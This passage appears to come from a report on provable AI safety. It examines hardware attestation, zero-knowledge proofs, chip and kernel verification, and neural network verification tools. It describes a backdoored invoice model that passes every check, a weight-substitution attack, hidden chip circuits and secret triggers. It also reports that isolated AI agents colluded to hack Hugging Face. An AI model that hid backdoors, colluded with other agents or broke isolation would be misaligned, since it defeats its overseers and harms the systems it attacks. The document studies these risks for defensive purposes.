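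The proposal also assumes that guards and inspections can rule out any other connection, such as a hidden radio. It would stop the data centre from sending out the results of secret work, but not from doing the work. Nobody has built the device yet, but its designers think a few engineers could make a demonstration version in a few months.

### A harmful model that passes every check

Suppose the company with the fraudulent invoice model publishes a commitment to the weights it trained to approve one supplier's forgeries, and then uses those weights for every invoice. When a forged invoice for $9,900 arrives, the model approves it.

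The company can provide a valid zero-knowledge proof because the declared weights did produce that answer. Attestation reports the expected hashes. An auditor who repeats the job gets the same result and a matching fingerprint, and the recorded traffic contains the same invoice and approval. The company could even prove that it followed its declared training procedure on the data it committed to, without revealing that the data includes the examples that taught the model to approve forged invoices.

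These methods are far more useful if the company secretly replaces an honest model with the fraudulent one after a regulator has tested it. The company could no longer give a valid zero-knowledge proof, because the new weights would not match the commitment to the honest version. A re-run would also reveal the swap if the auditor compared the numbers inside the network. Comparing only the answers could miss it, since the two models agree on nearly every invoice. A statistical fingerprint might also miss it, because the weights are so similar that the differences could fall within its margin of error.

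The regulator has to check that the commitment matches the model it tested, because the company could otherwise commit to any weights. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a provider keeps the advertised number of weights but chooses them so that the model does only the work of a much smaller one. The proof is still valid because the provider used exactly the weights it committed to.

A proof of training can show a customer who pays for fine-tuning whether the provider skipped some of the data or stopped early. A government that limits training can use one to check the number of steps in a declared run, although it would need other evidence that there were no undeclared runs. If a regulator has tested a model and found it acceptable, a proof of inference can confirm that customers' answers come from the same weights.

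## Proving that the chip itself is sound

A zero-knowledge proof protects customers from wrong answers even if the chip that ran the model is faulty or compromised, because a wrong answer would almost certainly fail the check. It does not stop the chip from leaking their data. Attestation and schemes in which the chip blocks forbidden programs depend much more heavily on the chip, since a flawed one could sign a false statement or run a forbidden program. These schemes therefore need evidence that the chip's design is correct and that the physical chip in the data centre matches it. Engineers have had far more success showing that a design is correct than showing that a physical chip matches it.

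### From bits to numbers

Engineers describe a chip in code that states what each register will hold after the next clock tick. Software turns this code into a network of logic gates and then into a layout for the factory. To verify the arithmetic, engineers prove that the code matches a specification written in ordinary mathematics. *Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance*, which covers multiplication, division and square roots on AMD's K7 processor, identifies a "semantic gap" between the code, which consists of logical operations on rows of bits, and the specification, which is about numbers and rounding.

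An adder shows how a proof can cross this gap. A one-bit adder takes two bits, *a* and *b*, and a carry *c* from the column to its right. It outputs a sum bit *s*, which is 1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1, and a new carry *d*, which is 1 if at least two of them are. The specification is:

*a* + *b* + *c* = 2*d* + *s*

There are only eight possible inputs, and the equation holds for all of them. If the inputs are 1, 1 and 0, for example, *s* is 0 and *d* is 1, and both sides equal 2.

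Engineers chain these adders together to add longer numbers. If the first *n* adders give the right total for the lowest *n* bits, the next adder gives the right total for *n* + 1 bits, by the same equation multiplied by 2^*n*. Checking eight cases and one step of induction therefore proves that a 64-bit adder is correct for all 2^128 pairs of inputs.

Division is much harder. Computers store most fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, as a limited number of digits and a power of two. The international standard for this arithmetic, IEEE 754, requires a divider to return the exact quotient, rounded once.

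### The Pentium fault of 1994

In 1994, users of Intel's Pentium processor found that it sometimes divided incorrectly. For 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727, it returned about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Intel estimated that the fault affected about one in 9 billion random divisions, so a billion random tests would have had only about a 10 per cent chance of exposing it. Replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million.

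The Pentium used a form of long division in base 4. At each step it looked at the leading bits of the remainder and the divisor, and used a table to choose the next digit of the answer from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. It then calculated:

new remainder = 4 × old remainder − digit × divisor

Negative digits let the chip correct an earlier digit that was slightly too large. But the later digits can add at most 2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 + … = 2/3 of a unit in the current digit's place, so they can correct the result only if the remainder never exceeds two-thirds of the divisor.

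Suppose the remainder is 0.65 times the divisor. Four times that is 2.6, so the correct digit is 2, which leaves a remainder of 0.6. If the table gives 0 instead, the remainder is 2.6, and no later digits can fix the answer. Five entries in the Pentium's table held 0 where they should have held 2.

An engineer proves the method correct by showing that every table entry keeps the remainder within the limit whenever the chip uses that entry. By induction, the remainder then stays within the limit throughout the division, and each step shrinks the error in the answer by a factor of four. An attempt at this proof would have failed at each of the five bad entries, however rarely the chip used them.

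### Proofs of arithmetic since the Pentium

Intel later used proofs on its own dividers. *Proof Engineering in the Large* describes how Kaivola and Kohatsu verified every operation that runs on the Pentium 4's division and square-root unit. They guided a theorem prover through the main argument and left the low-level steps to automatic tools.

Some proofs now need no such guidance. *Divider Verification Using Symbolic Computer Algebra and DDCO* (2023) reports fully automatic proofs for several divider designs, for numbers up to 512 bits long. In another 2023 project, engineers broke the problem into parts and reportedly needed 7.5 hours of machine time to prove that a divider for double-precision (64-bit) numbers was correct. The proof doesn't have to be run again unless someone changes the design.

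Simulating a circuit on all 2^128 pairs of 64-bit inputs would take about 10^22 years at a billion pairs a second. *Efficient and Exhaustive Floating Point Verification Using Sequential Equivalence Checking* reports that engineers from the chip designer Arm and the software company Mentor Graphics instead proved that Arm's circuits for double-precision multiplication and division matched a reference program.

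Multiplication matters most for AI, and it is hard for automatic tools to verify. These tools typically search for an input on which the circuit's output differs from the specification, and report a proof if they can show that none exists. *Formally Verified Synthesizable Floating-Point Data Types in ARCH HDL* (2026) describes a "multiplier wall" at which the leading tools stall when checking a fused multiply-add, which calculates *a* × *b* + *c* and rounds only once. A matrix multiplication can consist almost entirely of this operation.

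The project used automatic tools up to the limit of what they could handle, and proofs in Lean, a language for formal mathematics, beyond it. It also compared two versions of the circuit without having to analyze the multiplier. If both versions start from the same product, the tool can treat that product as an unknown number and compare only the steps that follow.

Intel has applied similar methods to a unit that multiplies pairs of numbers and adds up the products, as matrix multiplication requires. Its engineers report in *Achieving End-to-End Formal Verification of Large Floating-Point Dot Product Accumulate Systolic Designs* that their tool could neither prove nor disprove that the double-precision multiplier was correct until they split the proof into four steps. They also saved work by proving that if one row of the unit is correct, the other rows are too.

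For a matrix unit, "correct" may mean only that the circuit does what its manufacturer intended. In this sense, the A100 and the L40S could both be correct even though they gave different answers to the same small multiplication.

### Why engineers still simulate whole chips

Dividers and multipliers are small parts of a processor and have unusually clear specifications. To check a complete chip, engineers still rely mainly on simulation, running the design as a program on many random and hand-written tests.

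Proving a chip correct is hard partly because the number of possible states doubles with every extra bit of storage. Some methods avoid listing every state, but it is hard to predict when they will work. *Verifying Non-friendly Formal Verification Designs* (2024) compared three tools on a circuit that corrects errors in 64-bit data. One finished in a second, another took almost four and a half hours, and the third did not finish within the time limit.

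The parts also depend on one another. A proof about a divider might assume that nothing changes the divisor halfway through a division. Someone must then prove that the circuits controlling the divider never change it mid-division, and that proof will have assumptions of its own. *Formal that "Floats" High* (2025) attributes much of the difficulty of verifying even a floating-point adder to the interplay between control and arithmetic. A GPU also has to schedule thousands of threads and move their data through several layers of memory, and the specification has to describe all of this before anyone can prove that the chip does it correctly.

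Chip designers, like good programmers, presumably have reasons to believe that their work is correct, and Omohundro expects AI systems to turn those reasons into formal proofs. The proofs for the parts could then combine into a proof for the whole chip. This is plausible where one team understands the whole argument, but on a large chip, different teams design different blocks, and each may misunderstand what the others' blocks guarantee. Attempting a proof would help expose these misunderstandings, but the engineers would still have to decide what each block should do.

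### The seL4 kernel and proved isolation

Even on sound hardware, a flawed operating system can let one program read or alter another's data. The best-known proof that addresses this problem is for seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that the kernel's code follows its specification in every case. The kernel had about 8,700 lines in the programming language C and 600 lines of assembly code, which spells out individual machine instructions. Designing and writing it took about two person-years. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, nearly half of which went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse.

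Later proofs showed that, on a correctly configured system, a program can change only the data it has permission to change and cannot learn another program's secrets through any channel the mathematical model includes. For some processors, researchers also proved that the compiled machine code matches the C code, so users of those versions don't have to trust the compiler.

The proofs start from several assumptions:

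- The processor works as its description says.
- The hand-written assembly code and the code that starts the machine are correct.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches, its small stores of recently used data, correctly.
- No device reads or writes memory behind the kernel's back.

The assumption about devices matters for AI because seL4 runs on an ordinary processor, and a GPU attached to that processor normally reads and writes the system's main memory directly. Separate hardware must confine the GPU to permitted areas of memory, and the kernel's proof does not show that this hardware works. The proof's model also leaves out timing, so one program might still learn something about another from how long operations take.

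In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators found that agents meant to be isolated had exchanged messages and cooperated in the attack.

Whether proved isolation would have prevented this depends on how the agents communicated and reached the outside. If they exploited a bug in the software that separated them, a proof like seL4's could have ruled the bug out. If the configuration let all of them reach some shared service, they could have exchanged messages there without violating the specification. A stricter specification could have forbidden that, and a rule such as "no agent may send data to any address outside this list" is easy to state formally. But somebody would have had to identify every service on the list that agents could misuse. A proof about OpenAI's machines would also not have fixed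 weaknesses in Hugging Face's machines.

### AI-assisted verification down to a chip design

Proofs on the scale of seL4's may soon take much less labour. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) reports that he directed a group of AI agents for five weeks, using consumer subscriptions. The agents produced a verified compiler, a program that runs several tasks at once, and the design of a small processor. Lean checked the proofs, and no person reviewed them. Hickey spent his time on what the theorems should state and on the main design decisions.

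The evidence is stronger for some steps from program to chip than for others. Lean checked the step from the specification to the circuit descriptions that the proved software generated. Automatic equivalence checkers, which Lean did not verify, compared those descriptions with the files that the chip-design tools read, and then with the resulting network of gates. Hickey explains that Lean could not check these later steps because nobody had published a general tool for importing circuit descriptions into Lean.

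The proofs also left out much of the circuit. In the version he submitted on 10 August, 288 of the 902 one-bit storage cells, or 32 per cent, came from descriptions that Lean had checked. The AI agents had written the descriptions of the other 614 directly. The phrase "from application to silicon" could therefore wrongly suggest a proof of the whole processor.

The project's log records more than 250 errors that the agents or the proof checker caught during the mathematical work, including claims with the wrong scope and badly formed theorem statements. Hickey says that no incorrect proof entered the record. This fits Lahiri's experience with Python programs, where the proofs were sound but some of the theorems described the wrong thing. Hickey asks the AI to restate each theorem in simpler terms and prove that the restatement follows from the original. The reader then knows that the theorem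 establishes at least what the simpler version says, but not whether either version expresses what the user wanted.

Hickey specialises in formal methods and cautions that other people may not get the same results. His design is also tiny, with about 11,000 logic cells in its final version, while Nvidia's H100 has around 80 billion transistors. No physical chip exists yet, and delivery is estimated for May 2027. The project is good evidence that AI greatly reduces the labour of verifying small designs, but it provides little evidence about GPUs and none about manufactured chips.

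*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. The participants ranked the use of trusted execution environments to protect AI systems fourth in importance, tamper-proof hardware for storing model weights eighth, and formal verification of security properties ninth. None of these was among the six projects they considered most cost-effective.

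Gekker and colleagues propose using formal verification to prevent specific dangerous actions, such as an AI system sending out data without permission. This is close to what the seL4 proofs establish, and much more modest than proving that a model is not malign. Their agenda contains proposals rather than a working system. They disclose that one of them co-founded a company that could profit from their recommendation on formal verification.

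### Is this the chip in the proof?

Even a perfect proof of a GPU's design would not show that a particular machine matches that design. Dickson (2024) raises this problem in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. The factory may have made a mistake, or someone may have added a hidden circuit. To rule this out, an inspector would need the full design and might have to take the machine apart down to its smallest components. Giving inspectors that much access would create security risks. Dickson concludes that guarantees about physical systems are worth little without intensive and continuing inspection.

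He applies the same argument to online products, since a customer cannot tell whether a proof about a chatbot describes the system that is answering. This goes too far, because a zero-knowledge proof can show that an answer came from particular weights without anyone inspecting the chip. His argument is much stronger for secrecy and for rules that the chip has to enforce, because a hidden circuit could leak data or bypass a licence while every answer remained correct.

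Omohundro replies that people should design systems that others can verify, instead of trying to verify existing ones. For hardware, this could mean simpler chips with features that inspectors can examine, made in factories that also have to meet formal specifications. He and Tegmark also want sensors that detect tampering and erase the chip's secret keys. A chip without its keys can no longer sign statements about itself, so other machines would stop trusting it. Inspectors could check remotely that the keys still worked, so they would need to visit less often.

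Key erasure works well against someone who opens a chip after it leaves the factory, provided that the sensors detect the intrusion. A proof can show that the chip erases its keys whenever a sensor is triggered, but only physical tests can show whether drilling through the case triggers the sensor. FlexHEG's enclosure has the same weakness. Key erasure also does not help if someone altered the chip before it received its keys, because the altered chip would sign statements just as a sound one does.

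Verified manufacture addresses that earlier stage, but somebody then has to check the factory's machines and staff. Buyers can also take apart a random sample of chips. Like checking sampled steps of a training run, this works much better against a dishonest manufacturer who alters many chips than against a spy who alters one chip to target a single customer. Inspectors also have to recognise an altered chip, and researchers have shown that altered chips can evade inspection.

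Researchers have also carried out successful physical attacks on trusted execution environments in current use. Intel and AMD have responded that these products are not meant to protect against attacks that require physical access to the machine. That limit is reasonable for a bank that rents computers from a reputable cloud company, which guards its machines and has no wish to steal from its customers. But it makes the products a poor basis for enforcing a treaty, because the owner of the chips is the party that might cheat and can work on them in private for months.

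In that case Dickson's conclusion largely holds. A government that wants to rely on another country's chips would need seals, cameras and inspector visits as well as a proof of the design. But it wouldn't need complete certainty about every transistor if the inspections made secret tampering difficult and likely to be discovered. Some inspection would have to continue even if everybody were honest, because a chip that matched its design when new can wear out and start giving wrong answers without warning.

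## Proving properties of a trained network

A sound chip runs a fraudulent model as accurately as a legitimate one, so people who want guarantees also need evidence about the model. Such a guarantee is usually a property claim, which states that for every input in a certain region, the network's output stays within a permitted set. Researchers have proved thousands of these claims since 2017. Nearly all concern networks far smaller than a modern language model, and many cover only tiny changes to a single input.

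### Bounds and cases

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the common step between a network's multiplications that replaces negative numbers with zero:

ReLU(*x*) = max(0, *x*)

Suppose a tiny network computes *y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) for an input *x* between −1 and 1, and its specification requires that *y* never exceed 1.5. The quickest method, bound propagation, computes a range for each part of the network and combines the ranges. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so *y* is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the specification, because combining the ranges ignores that the first term reaches 1 only when *x* is 1, and the second only when *x* is −1.

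Splitting the problem into cases solves this. If *x* is zero or positive, the second term is 0 and *y* = *x*, which is at most 1. If *x* is negative, the first term is 0 and *y* = −*x*, which is also at most 1. The true maximum is therefore 1, and the network meets its specification.

A ReLU is undecided if the bounds on its input allow both positive and negative numbers. Each undecided ReLU has two cases, so *k* of them may produce 2^*k* cases. If the specification covered only values of *x* between 0.2 and 0.8, both ReLUs in the example would be decided and the proof would not need to be split into cases. Proving something about a small region is therefore much easier than proving it about a large one.

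Tighter bounds also reduce the need to split the problem into cases. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) never rises above the straight line (*x* + 1)/2, and ReLU(−*x*) never rises above (1 − *x*)/2. The two lines always add up to 1, which is the true maximum of ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), so no splitting is needed. Straight lines rarely fit a real network this well, so the leading tools calculate straight-line bounds, split the problem where the bounds are too loose, and calculate again.

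### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

The simplex method is a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities, but it cannot handle a ReLU directly. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a solver that splits every ReLU into two cases may need a number of simplex runs that grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) extended simplex to delay this splitting for as long as possible.

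Reluplex looks for a violation. In the tiny network, that would be a value of *x* for which *y* is greater than 1.5:

1. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate numbers and at first ignores the link between them. For example, it could set *x* to 0 and the two outputs to 1 and 0.6, which gives *y* = 1.6.
2. It then repairs the broken links. The first ReLU outputs 1 only if *x* is 1, but in that case the second must output 0, and *y* falls to 1.
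3. If the repairs keep failing, it splits on the sign of *x*. Both cases limit *y* to 1, so no violation exists.

Katz and colleagues tried this on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft and chooses among five pieces of advice, such as "clear of conflict" or a turn. Each network has 300 ReLUs, so in principle there could be 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90) cases. Earlier specialised tools could handle only networks with 10 to 20 units in a single layer.

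The researchers proved, for example, that a network always advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does when that aircraft is close and on a collision course. These proofs cover only the network's advice. Proving that the aircraft would miss each other would also require a model of how they fly.

Katz and colleagues also showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, because ReLUs can express logic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then 1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b*) is 1 when *a* or *b* is true and 0 when neither is. A network built from such parts can check whether a set of true and false values satisfies a logical formula, so finding out whether its output can ever reach 1 means finding out whether any values satisfy the formula. No known method answers all such questions in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists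 believe none exists.

The argument also has to force each input to be exactly 0 or 1. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, point out that a condition in the classic proof fails to do this, since every number from 0 to 1 satisfies it. They replace it with *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1) = 0, which only 0 and 1 satisfy in that range, so the hardness result still holds.

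This result matters for any chip that requires a proof before it runs a model. If a network violates a property, anyone can confirm the violation by running the network once on a bad input. But some properties that networks satisfy have no short proof, unless the problem classes NP and coNP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. This limit applies to the worst case. In the experiments with Reluplex, many ReLUs never needed splitting, which made the search at least ten times smaller.

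### What the tools could prove in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest annual contest between verification tools. For each problem, a tool had to prove a property or find a counterexample (an input that violates it) within a time limit. Thirteen tools took part, and the main track had 3,373 problems in 24 groups. The 2025 contest had eight teams and 16 groups in its main track (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

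The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems, or 94 per cent. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because almost a third of the problems involved sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 weights. A solved problem is also not necessarily good news about the network, since 1,182 of the solutions were counterexamples. The winner's results on six of the groups show how uneven the progress is:

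| Networks | Weights | Property | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Variants of a sentence get the right class | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice obeys rules across a range of situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to an image don't change its label | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Same | 0 | 36 | 9 |
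| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Same | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to chosen pixels don't change the label | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Some properties of the aircraft networks originally took days to check, and some checks never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

The number of weights does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 was by far the largest network in the table, but some of its 18 problems allowed changes to only a few pixels. The vision transformers were about 2,000 times smaller and had two or three layers, yet the winning tool failed on 77 of their 200 problems. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, multiplies numbers that both depend on the input and passes the results through exponential functions. Straight lines bound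 these operations less tightly. The transformer set also excluded properties that were easy to prove or disprove, so the tool would presumably have solved a larger share of an unfiltered set.

Another tool, ACT, reported proving all 200 transformer properties, but no other tool proved more than 123. Because the designers had removed most of the false properties, a tool that accepted every property as true would also have scored close to 100 per cent. ACT received penalties for ten answers in other groups, so its transformer result needs independent confirmation.

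Most of the image problems allow only small changes to one picture. For the transformers, each colour value could change by at most 1/255, or one level of brightness. A proof that a photograph of a cat keeps its label after such changes does not cover a different photograph. Such proofs would do little to expose the fraudulent invoice model. Engineers could prove that small changes to a thousand honest invoices would not alter its answers, and it would still approve forgeries from the favoured supplier. A property that covers a whole range of situations, like those of the aircraft networks, would be more useful if someone could state and prove it.

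The sentence classifiers come closest to the uses of a chatbot. One recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the tools then check every point in a box that contains the numbers for several rewordings of a sentence. The proof covers the small classifier but not the language model. Some points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may be harmless.

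Developers can train a network so that its properties are easier to prove, but this can reduce its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe a network trained to withstand changes of 2/255 that labelled 83.5 per cent of test images correctly. For 66.0 per cent of the images, α,β-CROWN could prove that no permitted change would alter the correct label. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of 8/255, these figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

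The verification tools can be wrong. The organisers penalised NeuralSAT for 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner for one. They did not require the tools to produce proofs that an independent checker could confirm, although they call this a longer-term goal. Proof-carrying code depends on such a checker. Without one, a chip that relied on these results would depend on the whole verification tool being correct.

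The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, supports Tegmark and Omohundro's prediction that AI would do much of the verification work. Its developers made it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. It solved 3,108 problems in the main track without a penalty, only 56 fewer than the winner, which draws on years of published research. But Vibecheck did not extend verification to much larger networks, and it did slightly worse than the winner on the vision transformers.

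### How far this is from a frontier model

In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says that a large language model has "a trillion parameters or so". That is about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and more than 13 million times as many as the larger vision transformer. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a few billion parameters are far too many for verification tools to handle usefully.

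*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that because proving properties of a network is so hard, the tools that scale best to larger networks are usually sound but incomplete. If such a tool reports a proof, the property holds, but the tool may fail to prove a property that is true.

Language also presents a difficulty that images do not, because a user can change a pixel's brightness slightly but can only replace a word with another word. The small model GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it has about 10^47 possible ten-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier that can only run the model and see its answers may have to try every prompt. The paper recommends using sets of prompts with a regular structure, such as all those that fit a pattern, so that a tool can handle many at once.

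*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports an attempt to certify that GPT-2's choice of next token would stay the same under small changes to the numbers that represent the prompt's words inside the model. The attempt covered the whole model, which has 124 million weights, and succeeded for 40 per cent of 50 samples with changes of up to 0.002. Changes this small probably never turn one word into another, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would respond to a different prompt.

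The guarantee is also weaker than it looks because it rests on testing rather than proof. An earlier version of the method multiplied an error estimate by 1.5 and certified 54 per cent of the samples, but some of its certificates were wrong. The researchers raised the multiplier to 2 and found no more errors in 450 checks, which is good evidence that the method works.

### Why a proof over real numbers may fail on a chip

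Most network verifiers treat weights and outputs as real numbers of unlimited precision, whereas chips round them. Manino and colleagues give an example with SoftSign, a function that some networks use instead of ReLU:

SoftSign(*x*) = *x* / (1 + |*x*|)

With exact arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as *x* increases. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but a slightly larger input, about 15.00000286, gives about 0.93749994. This happens because the 32-bit format cannot store the exact sum in the denominator, 16.00000286, so the computer rounds it up to about 16.0000038 and then divides by slightly too much. A proof that SoftSign never decreases is therefore correct for exact arithmetic but does not hold for the program.

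A difference in the eighth decimal place is usually harmless, but it can matter near the boundary between two decisions. Manino and colleagues cite research in which such differences were large enough to invalidate many proofs from network verifiers. They also tested whether tools that analyse ordinary software and account for rounding could do better, using 912 C programs that ranged from single functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 weights. They knew in advance which programs met their specifications (about half did), in some cases because they had tried every possible 32-bit input.

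On average, the eight tools gave the correct verdict on 11 per cent of the programs, the wrong one on 3 per cent, and no verdict on the rest. About one in five of the verdicts they gave was therefore wrong. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer, and giving them explicit code for the mathematical functions made little difference. Most of them improved sharply between 2023 and 2024, after the researchers released an earlier version of the test.

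Rounding also causes trouble in the competition. Under earlier rules, a counterexample counted even if it satisfied the conditions only approximately, so one tool could prove a property while another "disproved" it, and the organisers could count both answers as correct. In 2026, they ran each counterexample through one fixed version of a standard program and stopped allowing any tolerance on the input. They acknowledge that borderline cases may still give different results on other systems.

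Engineers can sometimes close this gap by leaving a margin for rounding error. In the tiny network, *y* never exceeds 1 in exact arithmetic. If rounding can add at most 0.01, the chip's answer never exceeds 1.01, well below the limit of 1.5. But the engineers first have to prove the 0.01 bound. It depends on the number format and the order of the additions, which differ between chips, and the worst-case error tends to grow with every layer. For a deep network in 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic, the margin might have to be so wide that the proof is useless.

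### Using a network's mechanism to shorten the proof

General-purpose tools do not use any information about the method a network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding that method could make proofs shorter. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's weights into an algorithm that people can understand.

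Researchers trained 151 tiny transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and the models were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average. A transformer's attention mechanism sets how much weight each part of the input gets. These models had learned to give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, and then to output the number with the most attention. Given 20, 20, 20 and 21, for example, a model would give about 53 per cent of its attention to the 21, which is more than the three 20s get together.

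The simplest proof runs the model on all 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, without using the mechanism. This takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy. A second proof uses the fact that the order of the numbers barely matters. It checks only inputs with at most three different numbers and uses the results to bound the rest. This takes about 2^25 operations, about four million times fewer, and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3 per cent. Proofs that rely more heavily on the mechanism need only about 2^21 operations, but the best of these guarantees only 70.2 per cent.

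The guarantees weaken because the weights also contain small, noise-like irregularities that the explanation does not account for. In practice these mostly cancel out, but a proof has to cover the worst case. If 12 unexplained terms could each shift the answer by 0.1, the proof must allow for a total shift of 1.2, even if the real total is almost always close to zero. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and identified this build-up of unexplained error as a key obstacle to using the approach on larger models.

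A guarantee of average accuracy also does not rule out rare, deliberate failures. A model that is right on at least 95.3 per cent of the 16.8 million inputs could be wrong on almost 800,000 of them, and someone hiding a secret trigger would need only one. This approach could in principle prove other properties.

### Replacing the network with code

Tegmark's group proposes to use the network only to discover an algorithm, and then to discard it. In his talk, Tegmark describes a trial with binary addition:

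1. The researchers trained a recurrent neural network, which reads its input one step at a time and keeps a summary of what it has read, to add binary numbers.
2. An automatic program studied the trained network and wrote Python code for the algorithm it had learned.
3. The researchers translated the code into Dafny, the verification language that Lahiri used, and proved that it adds all numbers correctly.

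The algorithm is the one children learn at school, and its proof can follow the one for a chip's adder.

Working with code avoids the noise that weakened the proofs about the tiny transformers. Those proofs had to cover the network's actual weights, including their irregularities. Here the code replaces the network, so there is no need to prove anything about the weights or to show that the code and the network always agree. If the network made a mistake on some rare input, the verified code would not repeat it.

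Tegmark calls the addition result a toy example, and one task can't show how often extraction succeeds. He announced a benchmark with a broader set of algorithmic tasks. Addition is also unusually favourable because people already knew both the specification and a short algorithm that meets it. Nobody has a comparable specification for a good translation or an honest business letter.

Tegmark expects that the vast majority of a large language model's weights store facts. If so, developers could move the facts into a database and would need proofs only for the much smaller set of algorithms that remained. As partial support, he cites his group's discovery of a map of the world stored in Llama 2, a language model. But dangerous behaviour could also be stored as a fact. In the invoice model, the fraud might become a database entry that marks one supplier as always trustworthy. A proof about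 the algorithm would not detect that entry, although an auditor could find it far more easily in a readable database than among billions of weights.

### Would the extracted code be as good?

Tegmark argues that machine learning is best at learning, and that when a trained network runs, it is "just another massively parallel architecture". On this view, ordinary code could do the same job without losing performance. Hatfield-Dodds replies that explicit software will not outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, so banning everything except explicit software would be uncompetitive.

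Tegmark is obviously right in one sense, because a programmer can write out a network's multiplications as ordinary code, with every weight as a constant, and the code will give the same answers. But that code will be as hard to verify as the network, so the disagreement is about whether there is code that performs as well as the network and is simple enough for someone to prove useful properties of it.

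Whether simpler code can replace a trained network and work as well depends on what the unexplained part of the network does. In a model that finds the largest of four numbers, the unexplained irregularities contribute almost nothing, so a programmer can discard them with almost no loss. In a model that recognises faces or translates poetry, what looks like noise might be millions of small, useful regularities with no shorter description. Discarding them would make the code simpler but worse, and keeping them would make it nearly as complex as the network. Success with addition doesn't show whether these models contain such regularities, because addition has a short algorithm.

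A better test would use a task where learned networks far outperform handwritten software, such as translation or image recognition. Researchers would extract code from a strong network and compare the two on new examples, with the same compute limit for both. They would also have to prove a useful property of the code that existing tools could not prove of the network. Otherwise, the code might have kept the network's performance only by staying just as opaque.

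The test would be more informative with networks of several sizes. If the code matched the networks' performance while growing much more slowly, that would be strong evidence for Tegmark's view. If it kept up only by growing as fast as the networks, or fell further behind as they improved, Hatfield-Dodds would be right about the tasks that matter most commercially. Developers could still use verified code for the parts of a system with clear specifications, such as arithmetic and access rules, but they would need other evidence for the rest.

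## What the impossibility theorems do and do not rule out

Most of the impossibility theorems cited against provable safety are correct, but they rule out much less than people often claim. Some critics cite a theorem from 1953 and several recent papers that build on it or on related results in logic. They believe these results show that nobody can prove a powerful AI system safe, so they see no point in experiments that could settle whether readable code can match a trained network.

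### Rice's theorem

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop or run forever, a question called the halting problem. Suppose such a procedure, *H*, existed. A programmer could use it to write a program *D* that takes the text of any program and applies *H* to check whether that program stops when given its own text. *D* then runs forever if *H* outputs "stops", and stops if *H* outputs "runs forever". When *D* is given its own text, it does the opposite of what *H* outputs, so *H* is wrong about *D*.

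Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, extended this result to almost anything people might want to know about a program's behaviour. His theorem covers every property that depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. Such properties are undecidable, which means no procedure gives the right answer for every program. The theorem doesn't cover a property like "has fewer than 1,000 lines", which anyone can check by counting.

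To see why, suppose a checker could determine whether any given program ever sends an e-mail. Someone who wanted to know whether program *T* stops on input *I* could write this new program:

1. Run *T* on *I* in a sealed-off part of memory, from which it cannot send anything.
2. Send an e-mail.

The new program sends an e-mail if and only if *T* stops on input *I*, so the checker could be used to solve the halting problem. No procedure can solve that problem for every program and input, so the checker cannot exist. The same argument applies if step 2 approves a forged invoice instead of sending an e-mail.

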